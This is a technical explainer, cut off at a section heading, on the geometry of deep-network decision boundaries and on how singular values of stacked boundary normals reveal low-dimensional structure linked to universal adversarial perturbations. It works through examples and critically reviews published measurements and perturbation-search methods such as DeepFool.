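# Low-dimensional structure in the decision-boundary normals of deep networks, and the singular-value analysis that detects it

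## What is a decision-boundary normal, and why collect many of them?

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, as when a neural network labels a photograph "cat" or "truck". The function divides the space of possible inputs into regions where every input gets the same label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two such regions meet. A single vector perpendicular to this surface, called the boundary normal, describes the surface's orientation near a particular photograph. It is also the direction in which the smallest change to the photograph switches its label.

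Researchers began collecting normals from many photographs after Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that adding the same faint pattern to every photograph could change the labels that well-known image networks gave to most of them. This would be surprising if the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions. The team therefore stacked the normals from many photographs into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals concentrate along a few directions. The values fell faster than those of a matrix of random vectors. Interpreting this result takes some geometry and an idea of how much concentration even the simplest classifier would show.

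### The boundary and the smallest change of label

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, d is 150,528. A classifier with L classes turns x into L scores, f_1(x) to f_L(x), and outputs the class with the highest score. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

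It is often easier to fix two classes, i and j, and study the difference of their scores, F(z) = f_i(z) − f_j(z). *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both define the boundary between i and j as the set where F is zero. This set is slightly too large, because it includes inputs where i and j tie but another class scores higher. Near the boundary point closest to x, the two definitions agree unless three classes tie there. The pairwise definition has the advantage of being a single equation in d unknowns, whose solutions normally form a surface of d − 1 dimensions.

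The minimal perturbation r(x) is the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that alters the label of x. Its length is the margin of x, the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. Strictly speaking, the two class scores only tie at x + r(x), and changing the label requires an arbitrarily small further step. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) address this in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* by defining the distance, for a linear model, as an infimum, the greatest lower bound on the lengths of perturbations that change the label.

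For example, let F be the linear function F(z) = 3z_1 + 4z_2 − 5 and let x = (3, 4), so F(x) = 20. The gradient of F, the vector of its partial derivatives, is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5. Moving from x directly against the gradient lowers F by 5 per unit of distance and reaches the boundary after 20/5 = 4 units. F falls more slowly in every other direction, so this is the shortest path to the boundary. The margin is therefore 4, the minimal perturbation is r(x) = (−2.4, −3.2), and the boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The same reasoning gives r(x) = −F(x)∇F/‖∇F‖² for every linear F, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length.

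The choice of Euclidean length matters. If we measured perturbations by their largest single-pixel change instead, the smallest perturbation in this example would change both coordinates by the same amount and would not be perpendicular to the boundary.

### Why r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle

The gradient of a deep network's score difference varies from point to point, so the linear argument does not carry over directly. However, the shortest path from a point to the boundary still meets the boundary at a right angle. Suppose x has label i, and let z = x + r(x) be the nearest boundary point, where the label changes from i to j. Then r(x) minimizes ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0.

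If z moves a tiny distance along the boundary in a tangent direction t, the squared length of the perturbation changes, to first order, by 2 r(x)·t times that distance. If r(x)·t were nonzero, moving z one way or the other would shorten the perturbation while keeping z on the boundary, so r(x) would not have been the smallest. Therefore r(x)·t = 0 for every tangent direction t, which means r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary.

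The gradient ∇F(z) is also perpendicular to the boundary. F is zero everywhere on the boundary, so its rate of change in any tangent direction t, ∇F(z)·t, is zero. The tangent directions span d − 1 of the d dimensions, so only one line is perpendicular to all of them, and both r(x) and ∇F(z) lie on it. Hence r(x) = λ∇F(z) for some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the problem. Here λ is negative because F falls from a positive value at x to zero at z.

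Being parallel to the gradient is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if an input lies inside a circular region but not at its centre, the line through the input and the centre meets the circle at right angles at two points, the nearest to the input and the farthest from it. Only the nearest point gives r(x).

The gradient must also be taken at z, because the gradient at x may point in a different direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restate an earlier result that the two directions agree to within any chosen angle if x is close enough to the boundary. This agreement isn't guaranteed for most inputs, so finding r(x) for a deep network takes an iterative search.

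Finally, the argument holds only if F is smooth at z with a non-zero gradient. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and these networks are not smooth everywhere. Walker and colleagues explain that such a network divides the input space into convex tiles and is exactly linear, up to a constant, on each. The gradient is undefined only on the edges between tiles, which take up no volume. But a corner of the boundary that juts towards the inputs can be the nearest boundary point for a whole cluster of them, even though it has no volume. At a corner r(x) still exists, but the boundary has no single perpendicular for it to match. Paiton and colleagues, who needed second derivatives to measure curvature, replaced the activation units with smooth ones and saw little effect on accuracy.

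### The normal matrix and its singular values

The boundary normal of x is r(x) divided by its length, so it has length 1. The normals ν_1, …, ν_n of n inputs form the columns of the d × n normal matrix N.

Dividing by length to form each column discards the margin, so an input next to the boundary counts the same as one far from it. Each column also keeps only the shortest direction to the boundary, although others may be nearly as short. Paiton and colleagues searched around each of 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within a short distance. For a conventionally trained network, perturbations of length 0.25 cut accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91% along the first direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. Two photographs with nearly the same set of short directions to the boundary could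 therefore contribute perpendicular columns, if a different direction was the shortest for each.

Singular values summarise how the columns of N spread out. For any unit vector u, the projection of ν_i onto u is u·ν_i, which lies between −1 and 1 and is close to ±1 when the two vectors nearly line up. The first left singular vector, u_1, is the unit vector that maximises the sum of the squared projections over all n normals, and the first singular value, σ_1, is the square root of that maximum sum.

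The direction u_1 also gives the line through the origin that passes closest to the normals in the least-squares sense. By Pythagoras, the squared length of ν_i, which is always 1, equals its squared projection onto a line plus its squared distance from that line. The line that maximizes the sum of squared projections therefore minimizes the sum of squared distances. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Best-fit Subspaces and Singular Value Decomposition (1)* (2019) introduce the subject this way.

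The second singular vector maximises the same total among directions perpendicular to the first, the third among directions perpendicular to both, and so on. The chapter *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* notes that, although the directions are chosen one at a time, the first k of them span the best-fitting k-dimensional subspace for every k. Texts that store data points as rows call these directions right singular vectors. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of N, which is the number of dimensions the normals span.

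Because every column has length 1, the singular values obey a budget. The vectors u_1, …, u_d form a complete set of perpendicular axes, and the squared projections of a vector onto a complete set of axes add up to its squared length. Each normal thus contributes exactly 1, and

σ_1² + σ_2² + … = n

whatever the classifier. A large first value has to come at the expense of the later ones. If all the normals lie on one line, σ_1 is √n and the rest are zero. If they are all perpendicular to one another, every one of the n singular values equals 1. Two normals at an angle of 60 degrees fall in between, with squared singular values of 1.5 and 0.5.

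Flipping the sign of a column doesn't change the total, because the total is a sum of squares. So this analysis gives the same result whether two inputs have the same weak direction or exactly opposite ones.

### What a linear classifier already gives

A linear model is a useful baseline for interpreting a low-dimensional set of normals from a deep network. With two classes, F(z) = w·z + b for some weight vector w. The gradient is w everywhere, so the boundary is a single hyperplane and every normal is w/‖w‖ or its negative. N therefore has rank 1. For 1,000 inputs, its first singular value is √1000, about 31.6, and all the others are zero.

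With L classes, let the score of class k be w_k·z + b_k. The boundary between classes i and j is where (w_i − w_j)·z + (b_i − b_j) = 0, so each normal is proportional to some difference w_i − w_j. Each difference equals (w_i − w_1) − (w_j − w_1), so all of them lie in the span of the L − 1 vectors w_k − w_1 with k ≠ 1. The rank of N is therefore at most L − 1, however many inputs one uses. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the dimension as exactly L − 1, which is right when those L − 1 vectors are linearly independent and too high otherwise.

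An example with three classes is enough to show this. If the weight vectors are orthonormal (length 1 and perpendicular to each other), the differences w_1 − w_2, w_1 − w_3 and w_2 − w_3 each have length √2, and dividing them by √2 gives three normals. The second is the sum of the other two, so all three lie in a plane. With one input per boundary, each pair of normals has an inner product of plus or minus ½, and the matrix of these inner products, with 1s on its diagonal, has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The singular values of N are the square roots of these eigenvalues: 1.225, 1.225 and 0. Their squares add up to 3 because there are three normals of length 1.

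The singular values depend on the mix of inputs as well as on the classifier. Suppose 100 inputs come from the same model, with 90 nearest to the boundary between classes 1 and 2 and five nearest to each of the other two boundaries. The squared singular values are then 92.5 and 7.5, compared with 50 and 50 for an even mix. The rank is still 2 and the weights have not changed, but the drop from the first value to the second now looks steep.

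ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this work, has 1,000 classes. The normals of a linear model with that many classes span at most 999 of the 150,528 input dimensions, about 0.7%. For CIFAR-10, they span at most nine of 3,072 dimensions, or 0.3%. Finding that a deep network's normals occupy a small fraction of the input space therefore means little on its own, because the same is true of a model with no hidden layers.

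Calling the normals "low-dimensional" requires stating what they are compared with. One comparison is the number of inputs, since n normals span at most n dimensions and 500 photographs therefore cannot reveal a 600-dimensional structure. Another is a set of random directions. A third is L − 1, the limit for a linear classifier with L classes. This limit does not apply to deep networks, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the subspace that approximately contains a deep network's normals typically has more dimensions than there are classes.

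The linear limit does not determine how the singular values behave before they reach zero. In the orthonormal model with L classes and one input for every pair of classes, all L − 1 non-zero singular values equal √(L/2). For a thousand classes, 999 values are about 22.4 and the rest are zero. A steady, steep decline from the first value would be a different kind of structure, which the number of classes alone would not explain.

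### Shared directions and shared weaknesses

A universal perturbation is one fixed vector v that changes the classifier's label for most inputs when added to them. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. The length of v must be capped, because a large enough vector would swamp any image. In their 2016 work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues capped the Euclidean length at 2,000 for ImageNet, where the average image had a length of about 50,000.

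A universal direction is a weaker notion. It is a fixed vector that changes the label of most inputs when it is added or subtracted, with the sign chosen for each input. In the two-class linear model, moving every input along −w pushes one class over the boundary and the other deeper into its own region. If the classes are balanced, a single vector therefore fools at most half of the inputs, but a long enough vector fools all of them when its sign can be chosen for each input.

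Suppose the boundary near x is flat. Adding v moves x across it when the component of v along the normal, v·ν(x), is at least as large as the margin. If v is at 30 degrees to the normal, it must be about 1.15 times as long as the minimal perturbation; at 60 degrees, it must be twice as long. If the normals of a set of inputs all lie within 30 degrees of a common vector u, then a single vector along u, about 15% longer than the largest margin among them, moves every input across the boundary.

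If the normals were unrelated, no short vector could cross many of the boundaries at once. In d dimensions, a typical random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along any given normal, which is 1/388 for 150,528 dimensions. A vector chosen independently of the normals therefore has to be several hundred times longer than the margin to cross a boundary. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random noise needs a length of roughly 20,000 to fool the network on most ImageNet photographs, ten times their cap on universal perturbations. They argued that if the boundaries were uncorrelated, even the best universal perturbation would need to be about that long, but theirs was far shorter. They therefore looked for the correlation directly in the singular values of N, and hypothesized that a small subspace shared by the normals is part of the reason universal perturbations exist.

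Aligned normals are at best part of the reason universal perturbations exist. N does not record sign, so aligned normals suggest a universal direction but not necessarily a universal perturbation. N also leaves out margins, and an input can share the common direction but be too far from the boundary for a short vector to reach it. The crossing condition also assumes a flat boundary. Where the boundary bends towards the input, a vector may cross it much sooner than the normal would suggest, so a network could have universal perturbations along directions in which its normals have almost no component.

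## What do the singular values of measured normals look like?

In their 2016 work on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the best-known singular values of boundary normals, using CaffeNet, an early convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters). Later teams computed similar values for smaller images, mostly with directions that take less computation to find than true normals. For normally trained networks, the values fall quickly in every case. Most of the published results are curves without numbers, so it is much less clear how much of the normals' squared length the first few directions capture.

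### The CaffeNet curve

The team computed the normal matrix N for photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 images kept apart from the training data. For comparison, they built a second matrix by drawing its columns uniformly at random from the unit sphere.

The singular values of the random matrix fall slowly, while those of N fall quickly. If the two matrices have the same number of columns, their squared singular values have the same sum, so the curve for the normals must start above the random curve and end below it.

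Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't state how many images they used for the curve, but their plot's horizontal axis runs to 50,000, so they probably used the whole validation set. A matrix of 50,000 random columns in 150,528 dimensions would have nearly all its singular values between 0.42 and 1.58, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. If all 50,000 normals lay on one line, the first singular value would be √50,000, or about 224.

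The vertical axis stops at 5. If no singular value exceeds that, the first 100 directions capture at most 100 × 25 / 50,000, or 5%, of the normals' total squared length, compared with about 0.5% for the random matrix. But the axis may cut off the top of the curve, in which case the share could be far larger. The team does not report this share.

They concluded that the fast decline confirms large correlations and redundancies in the decision boundary, and suggests that a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input contains most of the normals. The comparison with random columns supports the first claim, although columns as smooth as natural images would make a stricter baseline. For the second claim, they don't report how many dimensions the subspace has or how much of the normals' energy it captures. Subspaces of 100 and 5,000 dimensions would both be small compared with the input's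 150,528, but they would have very different implications.

### A test on new photographs

Singular vectors fit the images used to compute them better than they fit other images, so the team tested theirs on new images. They chose a random vector of length 2,000 in the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to each new image. The vector changed nearly 38% of the labels. Random vectors of the same length from the whole input space changed only 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation changed about 85%.

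The gap between 38% and 10% is good evidence that new images are unusually sensitive to directions in the subspace. It is harder to infer from the 38% how concentrated the normals are. A random vector of length 2,000 in the 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along a normal that lies entirely inside the subspace. If only a share p of the normal's squared length lies inside, the typical component is 200√p.

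Random noise needs a length of roughly 20,000, and dividing that by √d gives a typical margin of about 50. If the boundaries were flat and every margin were 50, p would have to be about two thirds to give a fooling rate of 38%.

However, the same assumptions fail for random noise. A random vector of length 2,000 in the whole space has a typical component of only about 5 along a normal, a tenth of the margin of 50. It should fool almost no images, but it fools 10%. Some photographs must therefore lie much closer to the boundary than 50, or have boundaries that bend towards them. Either could also raise the fooling rate within the subspace, so the 38% rate there can't replace a measurement of captured energy.

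Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this test to check their hypothesis that the shared subspace partly explains universal perturbations. They attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to how the vector is chosen, since their algorithm searches for a good direction and the test picks one at random. This is plausible, but they don't report how much of the universal perturbation lies inside the subspace, which would be the direct check.

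"Universal adversarial perturbations" also tests simpler fixed vectors on CaffeNet, including the average ImageNet image, a perturbation computed for one random photograph, and the sum of the perturbations for many photographs. At comparable lengths, all of these fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation. Opposite perturbations cancel in the sum, whereas flipping a perturbation's sign does not change the singular values.

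The team published singular values only for CaffeNet, although they found universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks, with fooling rates on the validation set between 82.0% and 90.3% at length 2,000. For GoogLeNet, another of the six, they computed five universal perturbations, each from a different shuffling of the training images. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, about what one would expect from two random vectors in 100 dimensions. GoogLeNet therefore seems to have many distinct universal perturbations, which would be surprising if a single direction dominated its normals.

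### Later measurements on smaller images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, came closest to repeating the CaffeNet experiment. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10, and compared three kinds of direction:

- DeepFool directions, which come from an iterative search for the minimal perturbation and so approximate the boundary normals.
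- Gradients of the loss, the error that training reduces, taken at the image itself.
- Directions from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which keeps only the sign of each entry of that gradient and changes every pixel by the same amount.

The singular values dropped similarly for all three, with both 500 and 10,000 test images. This extends the finding to a second network and data set and suggests that the kind of direction has little effect on the shape of the curve.

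Similar singular-value curves don't imply a shared subspace, because rotating all the columns of a matrix together can change the subspace they span without changing its singular values. When Kamath and colleagues displayed the top singular vectors as images, those from gradients and DeepFool were concentrated in a few regions, while those from FGSM were more spread out.

They also give no numerical values for the curves and describe no comparison with random columns. The comparison matters most for the larger sample. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a matrix with 10,000 columns has at most 3,072 non-zero singular values. Even with random columns, those values would fall from about 2.8 to 0.8.

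#### Standard and adversarial training on MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small handwritten digits in ten classes. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one, which learns from perturbed images. The normally trained network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and classified 99.3% of the test digits correctly.

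The columns of their matrix were FGSM perturbations, which can differ considerably from normals. FGSM takes the sign of each entry of the gradient, which turns its direction by about 37 degrees if the entries follow a bell curve, and by more if a few pixels dominate.

For the normal network, the singular values fell quickly. The team drew random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors, limiting the change to any one pixel. These vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average, compared with the team's figure of 8–10% for an ordinary random perturbation. The team computed the singular vectors and the fooling rate on separate parts of the test set, so the result doesn't come only from fitting the vectors to the images used to test them.

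The normals of a linear classifier with ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so five directions are not as few as they may sound. Two other results suggest that this network was close to linear. First, the team removed the activation functions, kept the same weights, and used the resulting linear network to compute a universal perturbation for each class. These perturbations lined up well with the first few singular vectors. Second, they fitted flat hyperplanes to points on the boundaries between pairs of classes, and 38 of the 81 fits had an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fast decline on MNIST may therefore be due more to the small number of classes than to anything specific to deep networks.

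For the adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled it on only 1.7% of images. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the perturbations for different images no longer share a direction. The slower decline supports the weaker claim that the perturbations share less than they did before adversarial training.

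The 1.7% figure adds little evidence for this, because adversarial training also moves the boundary away from the images, as Paiton and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. A vector of the same size would therefore fool the network less often even if the normals hadn't changed direction.

None of the 81 hyperplane fits reached 0.9 for the adversarially trained network. This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, because they measured curvature near individual boundary points, while a hyperplane fit covers points from many images. A boundary can be flat around each image and still face different directions around different images, and the singular values of its normals would then fall slowly.

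#### One dominant direction in two-class problems

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers with only two classes. They computed the gradient of the network's output at each of 1,000 inputs and scaled it to length 1. They did this for three networks:

- a two-layer network with random weights, on simulated data
- a two-layer network in which they trained only the output layer, also on simulated data
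- LeNet, a small convolutional network that they trained fully to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 8 apart.

In each case, the largest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance matrix was much larger than the others. These eigenvalues play the same role as the squared singular values of N, divided by the number of inputs. On separate test data, the fooling rate of the top eigenvector rose rapidly as its allowed length increased.

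Gradients at the inputs are a reasonable substitute for normals if they change little between the input and the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues report that this holds for ReLU networks, both with random weights and after training.

A two-class linear classifier has only one normal direction, so a dominant eigenvalue is not surprising in the trained networks. It is more surprising in a network with random weights, where it arises because the gradients for different inputs share a large component. The gradient of a two-layer ReLU network is the sum of one vector for each active hidden unit, and each unit is active for about half of the random inputs. The gradient equals half the sum over all units, which is the same for every input, plus a remainder in which each unit contributes plus half its vector if it is active and minus half if it is not. With random weights, the two parts have about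 the same length, so a single direction accounts for about half of the gradients' squared length before any training.

This shared part is also the average gradient, so subtracting the average would remove it. Dohmatob and colleagues subtract the average in the covariance formula in their main text, but not in the version in an appendix. For a two-class linear classifier, where every gradient is the same, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1 without the subtraction and 0 with it. The size of the dominant eigenvalue is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

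Scaling the gradients to length 1 also affects the singular values. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a universal attack that starts from the dominant eigenvector of a similar matrix, built from loss gradients at their original lengths. In that matrix, a gradient ten times as long counts a hundred times as much, so a few images with large gradients could produce a large first eigenvalue even if most images' gradients pointed in other directions.

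### Vision transformers and other recent models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no singular values of stacked boundary normals for vision transformers, other large image models, or models of data other than images. The direct evidence therefore comes from older or smaller convolutional networks. Several recent papers report low-dimensional structure in related quantities, but none shows whether many inputs share the same weak directions.

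*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in subject. Liu, Shi and colleagues attacked a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed how much the attack changed the singular values of the image's colour channels. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero, and they concluded that adversarial perturbations are "intrinsically low-rank". But this result describes the pattern of pixels within a single perturbation. The perturbations for different photographs could each be low-rank and still all be perpendicular to one another.

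Their theoretical argument has the same limitation. If the network is nearly linear around an image, the minimal perturbation is a combination of the gradients of the C class scores at that image, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. But the gradients can differ from image to image, so the argument doesn't bound how many dimensions the perturbations of many images span together.

Liu and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence that gradients have something in common across images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them, on gradients from one model. When they restricted attacks on other models to the compressed space, the attacks became more effective and needed fewer queries. However, what the gradients have in common could simply be the smoothness of natural images.

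*From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025) examines the features, or internal representations, that several vision transformers compute. A small subspace is enough to describe the features of any single image, but a fixed subspace that works for almost all images needs far more dimensions, often nearly as many as the whole feature space. The networks' boundary normals might behave differently from their features, but the result is a good reason not to infer a shared subspace from measurements on single images.

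Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each CIFAR-10 image, so the same caution applies to the directions in which they found the boundary to be close. Fifty such directions around one image could overlap completely with fifty around another, or hardly at all.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses singular vectors, but takes them from a linear transformation inside a model that combines images with text. It defines its subspaces from the directions that this transformation stretches most or least. These directions depend only on the model's weights, whereas N also depends on where the inputs lie relative to the boundary.

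The closest result for data other than images is in *Subspace Defense* (2024), which combines many inputs in one matrix. It uses SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, and records how an attack changes each sentence's features inside a language model. The singular values of these changes fall faster than those of the attacked sentences' features. However, the changes are not minimal perturbations and lie in feature space, not input space. SST-2 also has only two classes, so even a linear classifier on these features would have normals that all lie on one line.

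## How is the analysis carried out, step by step?

The analysis has eight steps, from choosing the inputs to testing the resulting subspace on new inputs. Most steps involve a choice that affects the singular values, so two teams can get different values from the same network.

### Choosing the inputs

Misclassified inputs have boundary normals too, because r(x) depends on the label the network gives x, whether or not that label is right. But some methods search for the nearest point that the network labels wrongly. For a misclassified photograph, that point is the photograph itself, so the search can return a zero vector, which has no direction. Paiton and colleagues set up their search this way and used only correctly classified photographs, so their results don't cover misclassified inputs.

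The mix of classes affects how quickly the singular values fall, even for a linear classifier. Paiton and colleagues took ten photographs from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but equal numbers of photographs don't guarantee an even mix of boundaries. In their normally trained network, the classes near photographs of cars were much less varied than those near photographs of trucks. It therefore helps to record which two classes the boundary separates for each normal.

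The analyst should set aside a random sample of the inputs from each class before computing any singular vectors. Near-duplicate photographs should stay on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy.

### Finding r(x) with DeepFool

If the score difference F is linear, the minimal perturbation is exactly r(x) = −F(x)∇F/‖∇F‖². *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an algorithm that applies this formula repeatedly to a deep network. At each step, the algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation. It stops when the label changes.

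With more than two classes, DeepFool must also choose which boundary to aim for. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the update. If the input has label i and the search has reached x_t, the algorithm picks the class j ≠ i with the smallest value of

|f_j(x_t) − f_i(x_t)| / ‖∇f_j(x_t) − ∇f_i(x_t)‖.

This ratio estimates the distance to the boundary between i and j. Writing w for ∇f_j(x_t) − ∇f_i(x_t), the next point is

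x_{t+1} = x_t + |f_j(x_t) − f_i(x_t)| w / ‖w‖².

The result is only approximately minimal. For example, let F(z) = 4 − z_1² − 4z_2², which is positive inside an ellipse, and start from x = (1, 0.5). At x, F is 2 and its gradient is (−2, −4), so the first step is (0.2, 0.4) and leads to (1.2, 0.9). F is −0.68 there, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. The step has length 0.447, but the nearest boundary point is only 0.350 away. The step's direction is also off by about 8 degrees, because DeepFool used the gradient at x, which is not quite parallel to the boundary's normal at the nearest point.

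*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for a two-class network with a smooth enough gradient and a boundary close enough to the input, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary. Their proof doesn't show that this point is the nearest one, or that the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle.

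The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a version of DeepFool that lets the user set the number of classes to test, a stopping criterion that prevents vanishing updates, and a maximum number of steps. Testing only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes saves time but can miss the nearest boundary if it belongs to an untested class. If the label has not changed after the maximum number of steps, that input has no usable normal.

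### More accurate searches

SuperDeepFool, the method of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, adds a correction to the direction. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient w of the score difference at the end point and projects the perturbation onto it:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²) w.

In the ellipse example, the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is (−2.4, −7.2), and the projection changes the perturbation from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.14, 0.42). Its direction is within a tenth of a degree of the true one. The perturbation is still too long, but shortening it until it ends on the boundary gives the correct length of 0.350.

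Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared this method with DeepFool and five other searches for small perturbations. The table gives their results on ImageNet for a normally trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

| Search | Median length of perturbation | Average gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 |
| ALMA (augmented Lagrangian method) | 0.10 | 100 |
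| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN (fast minimum-norm) | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| DDN (decoupled direction and norm) | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 |

DeepFool's median perturbation was more than three times as long as the best one, so its end points were often far from the nearest boundary point. For 10,000 images, SuperDeepFool would need far fewer gradients than the Carlini–Wagner attack, about 370,000 compared with about 827 million.

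SuperDeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbation. In the SuperDeepFool paper's own tests on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the median perturbation was 1.26 for ALMA, 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 5.31 for DeepFool. It is therefore sensible to run at least two searches on each input and keep the shortest perturbation.

Paiton and colleagues instead used Ipopt, a general-purpose optimiser, and required the perturbed image's pixel values to stay in the valid range, from 0 to 1. This constraint is reasonable for an attack, but it can distort the measured normal. If the shortest path to the boundary would take a black pixel below 0, the constraint holds that pixel at 0, and the resulting perturbation is no longer perpendicular to the boundary. The problem could be serious for MNIST, where most pixels are black. To measure normals, it is better to let pixels leave the valid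 range, or at least to report how many reach its limits.

The units of the input also affect the result. Many networks rescale each colour channel before processing an image. If the scaling factors differ between channels, the nearest boundary point in rescaled units can differ from the nearest one in pixel units. All the normals, and any perturbation built from them, therefore need to be in the same units.

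### Checking that the result is a normal

The check first shortens r until x + r lies on the boundary, by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. It then computes the cosine of the angle between r and the gradient of f_j − f_i at that point, where j is the label on the far side. The cosine is 1 for a true minimal perturbation across a smooth boundary.

A perturbation can have a cosine slightly below 1 and still point in a noticeably wrong direction. In the ellipse example, DeepFool's perturbation has a cosine of 0.99 after shortening, although its direction is 8 degrees away from the true one. Even a cosine of exactly 1 doesn't prove that the boundary point is the nearest, which is another reason to compare the lengths of the perturbations that different searches find.

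DeepFool can do much worse on deep networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine between r and the gradient at x + r for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was 0.89 for LeNet, 0.14 for ResNet-18, and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper network. The best version of SuperDeepFool reached 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80 respectively.

They took these gradients without first shortening r, so some of the error may come from overshooting the boundary. When they shortened r for ResNet-18, DeepFool's cosines still did not cluster around 1.

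This result casts doubt on some of the published singular values. Kamath and colleagues computed DeepFool directions for the same architecture and data set, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If their directions were as inaccurate as these, their curve is weak evidence about boundary normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues probably also used DeepFool for their CaffeNet curve, and they don't report a cosine check.

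Errors in the computed directions affect the singular values differently depending on whether the errors are related. If every computed direction has a cosine c with the true normal and is otherwise random, the energy that a fixed low-dimensional subspace captures is multiplied by about c². About half of it remains when c = 0.72, and only 2% when c = 0.14. Random errors therefore hide real structure. But if the search tends to produce the same error on every image, the errors create structure that the normals don't have.

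When a search doesn't reach a high cosine, a useful fallback is to make the column from the gradient at the boundary point instead of from r. This gradient is exactly perpendicular to a smooth boundary there, even though the point may not be the nearest to x. Dropping the input instead could bias the sample towards inputs with simple boundaries. The results should include the number of failures in either case.

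### Normals, loss gradients and sign steps

Many studies avoid the search for r(x) by using the gradient of the loss at the input, or only its signs, as in FGSM. Each takes one gradient computation per input, but neither is the same as a boundary normal.

The difference between a loss gradient and a normal is easiest to see for the usual training loss, cross-entropy. If y is the correct class and p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, the gradient of the loss at x is

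Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y).

With two classes, this sum has only one term, so the loss gradient is parallel to the gradient of the score difference at x. It differs from the normal only as much as the score-difference gradient changes between x and the boundary.

With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a mixture of several directions, weighted by the probabilities, even for a linear classifier. Suppose there are three classes with orthonormal weight vectors and the correct class is 1. If the other two classes have equal probabilities, the loss gradient points along w_2 + w_3 − 2w_1, which is 30 degrees from the normal of the boundary with class 2 and 30 degrees from that of the boundary with class 3. This mixing can make the gradients for different inputs look more alike than the normals do.

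For a linear classifier, the loss gradients stay within the span of the weight differences, so L classes still give at most L − 1 dimensions. Sign steps can leave that span. Suppose the gradients for many inputs all lie in one plane. As a vector turns within that plane, its entries generally change sign at different angles. Each change alters a single entry of the sign vector, so together the sign vectors can span every dimension of the input space. Gradients with rank 2 can therefore produce sign steps whose rank is limited only by the number of inputs or pixels.

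If the claim is about the decision boundary, the columns of the matrix should be normals to that boundary. Loss gradients are a reasonable substitute if they nearly match the normals on a few hundred inputs where both are computed. Analyzing FGSM steps can still be useful, but the resulting singular values describe the attack more directly than the boundary.

### Unit length and centring

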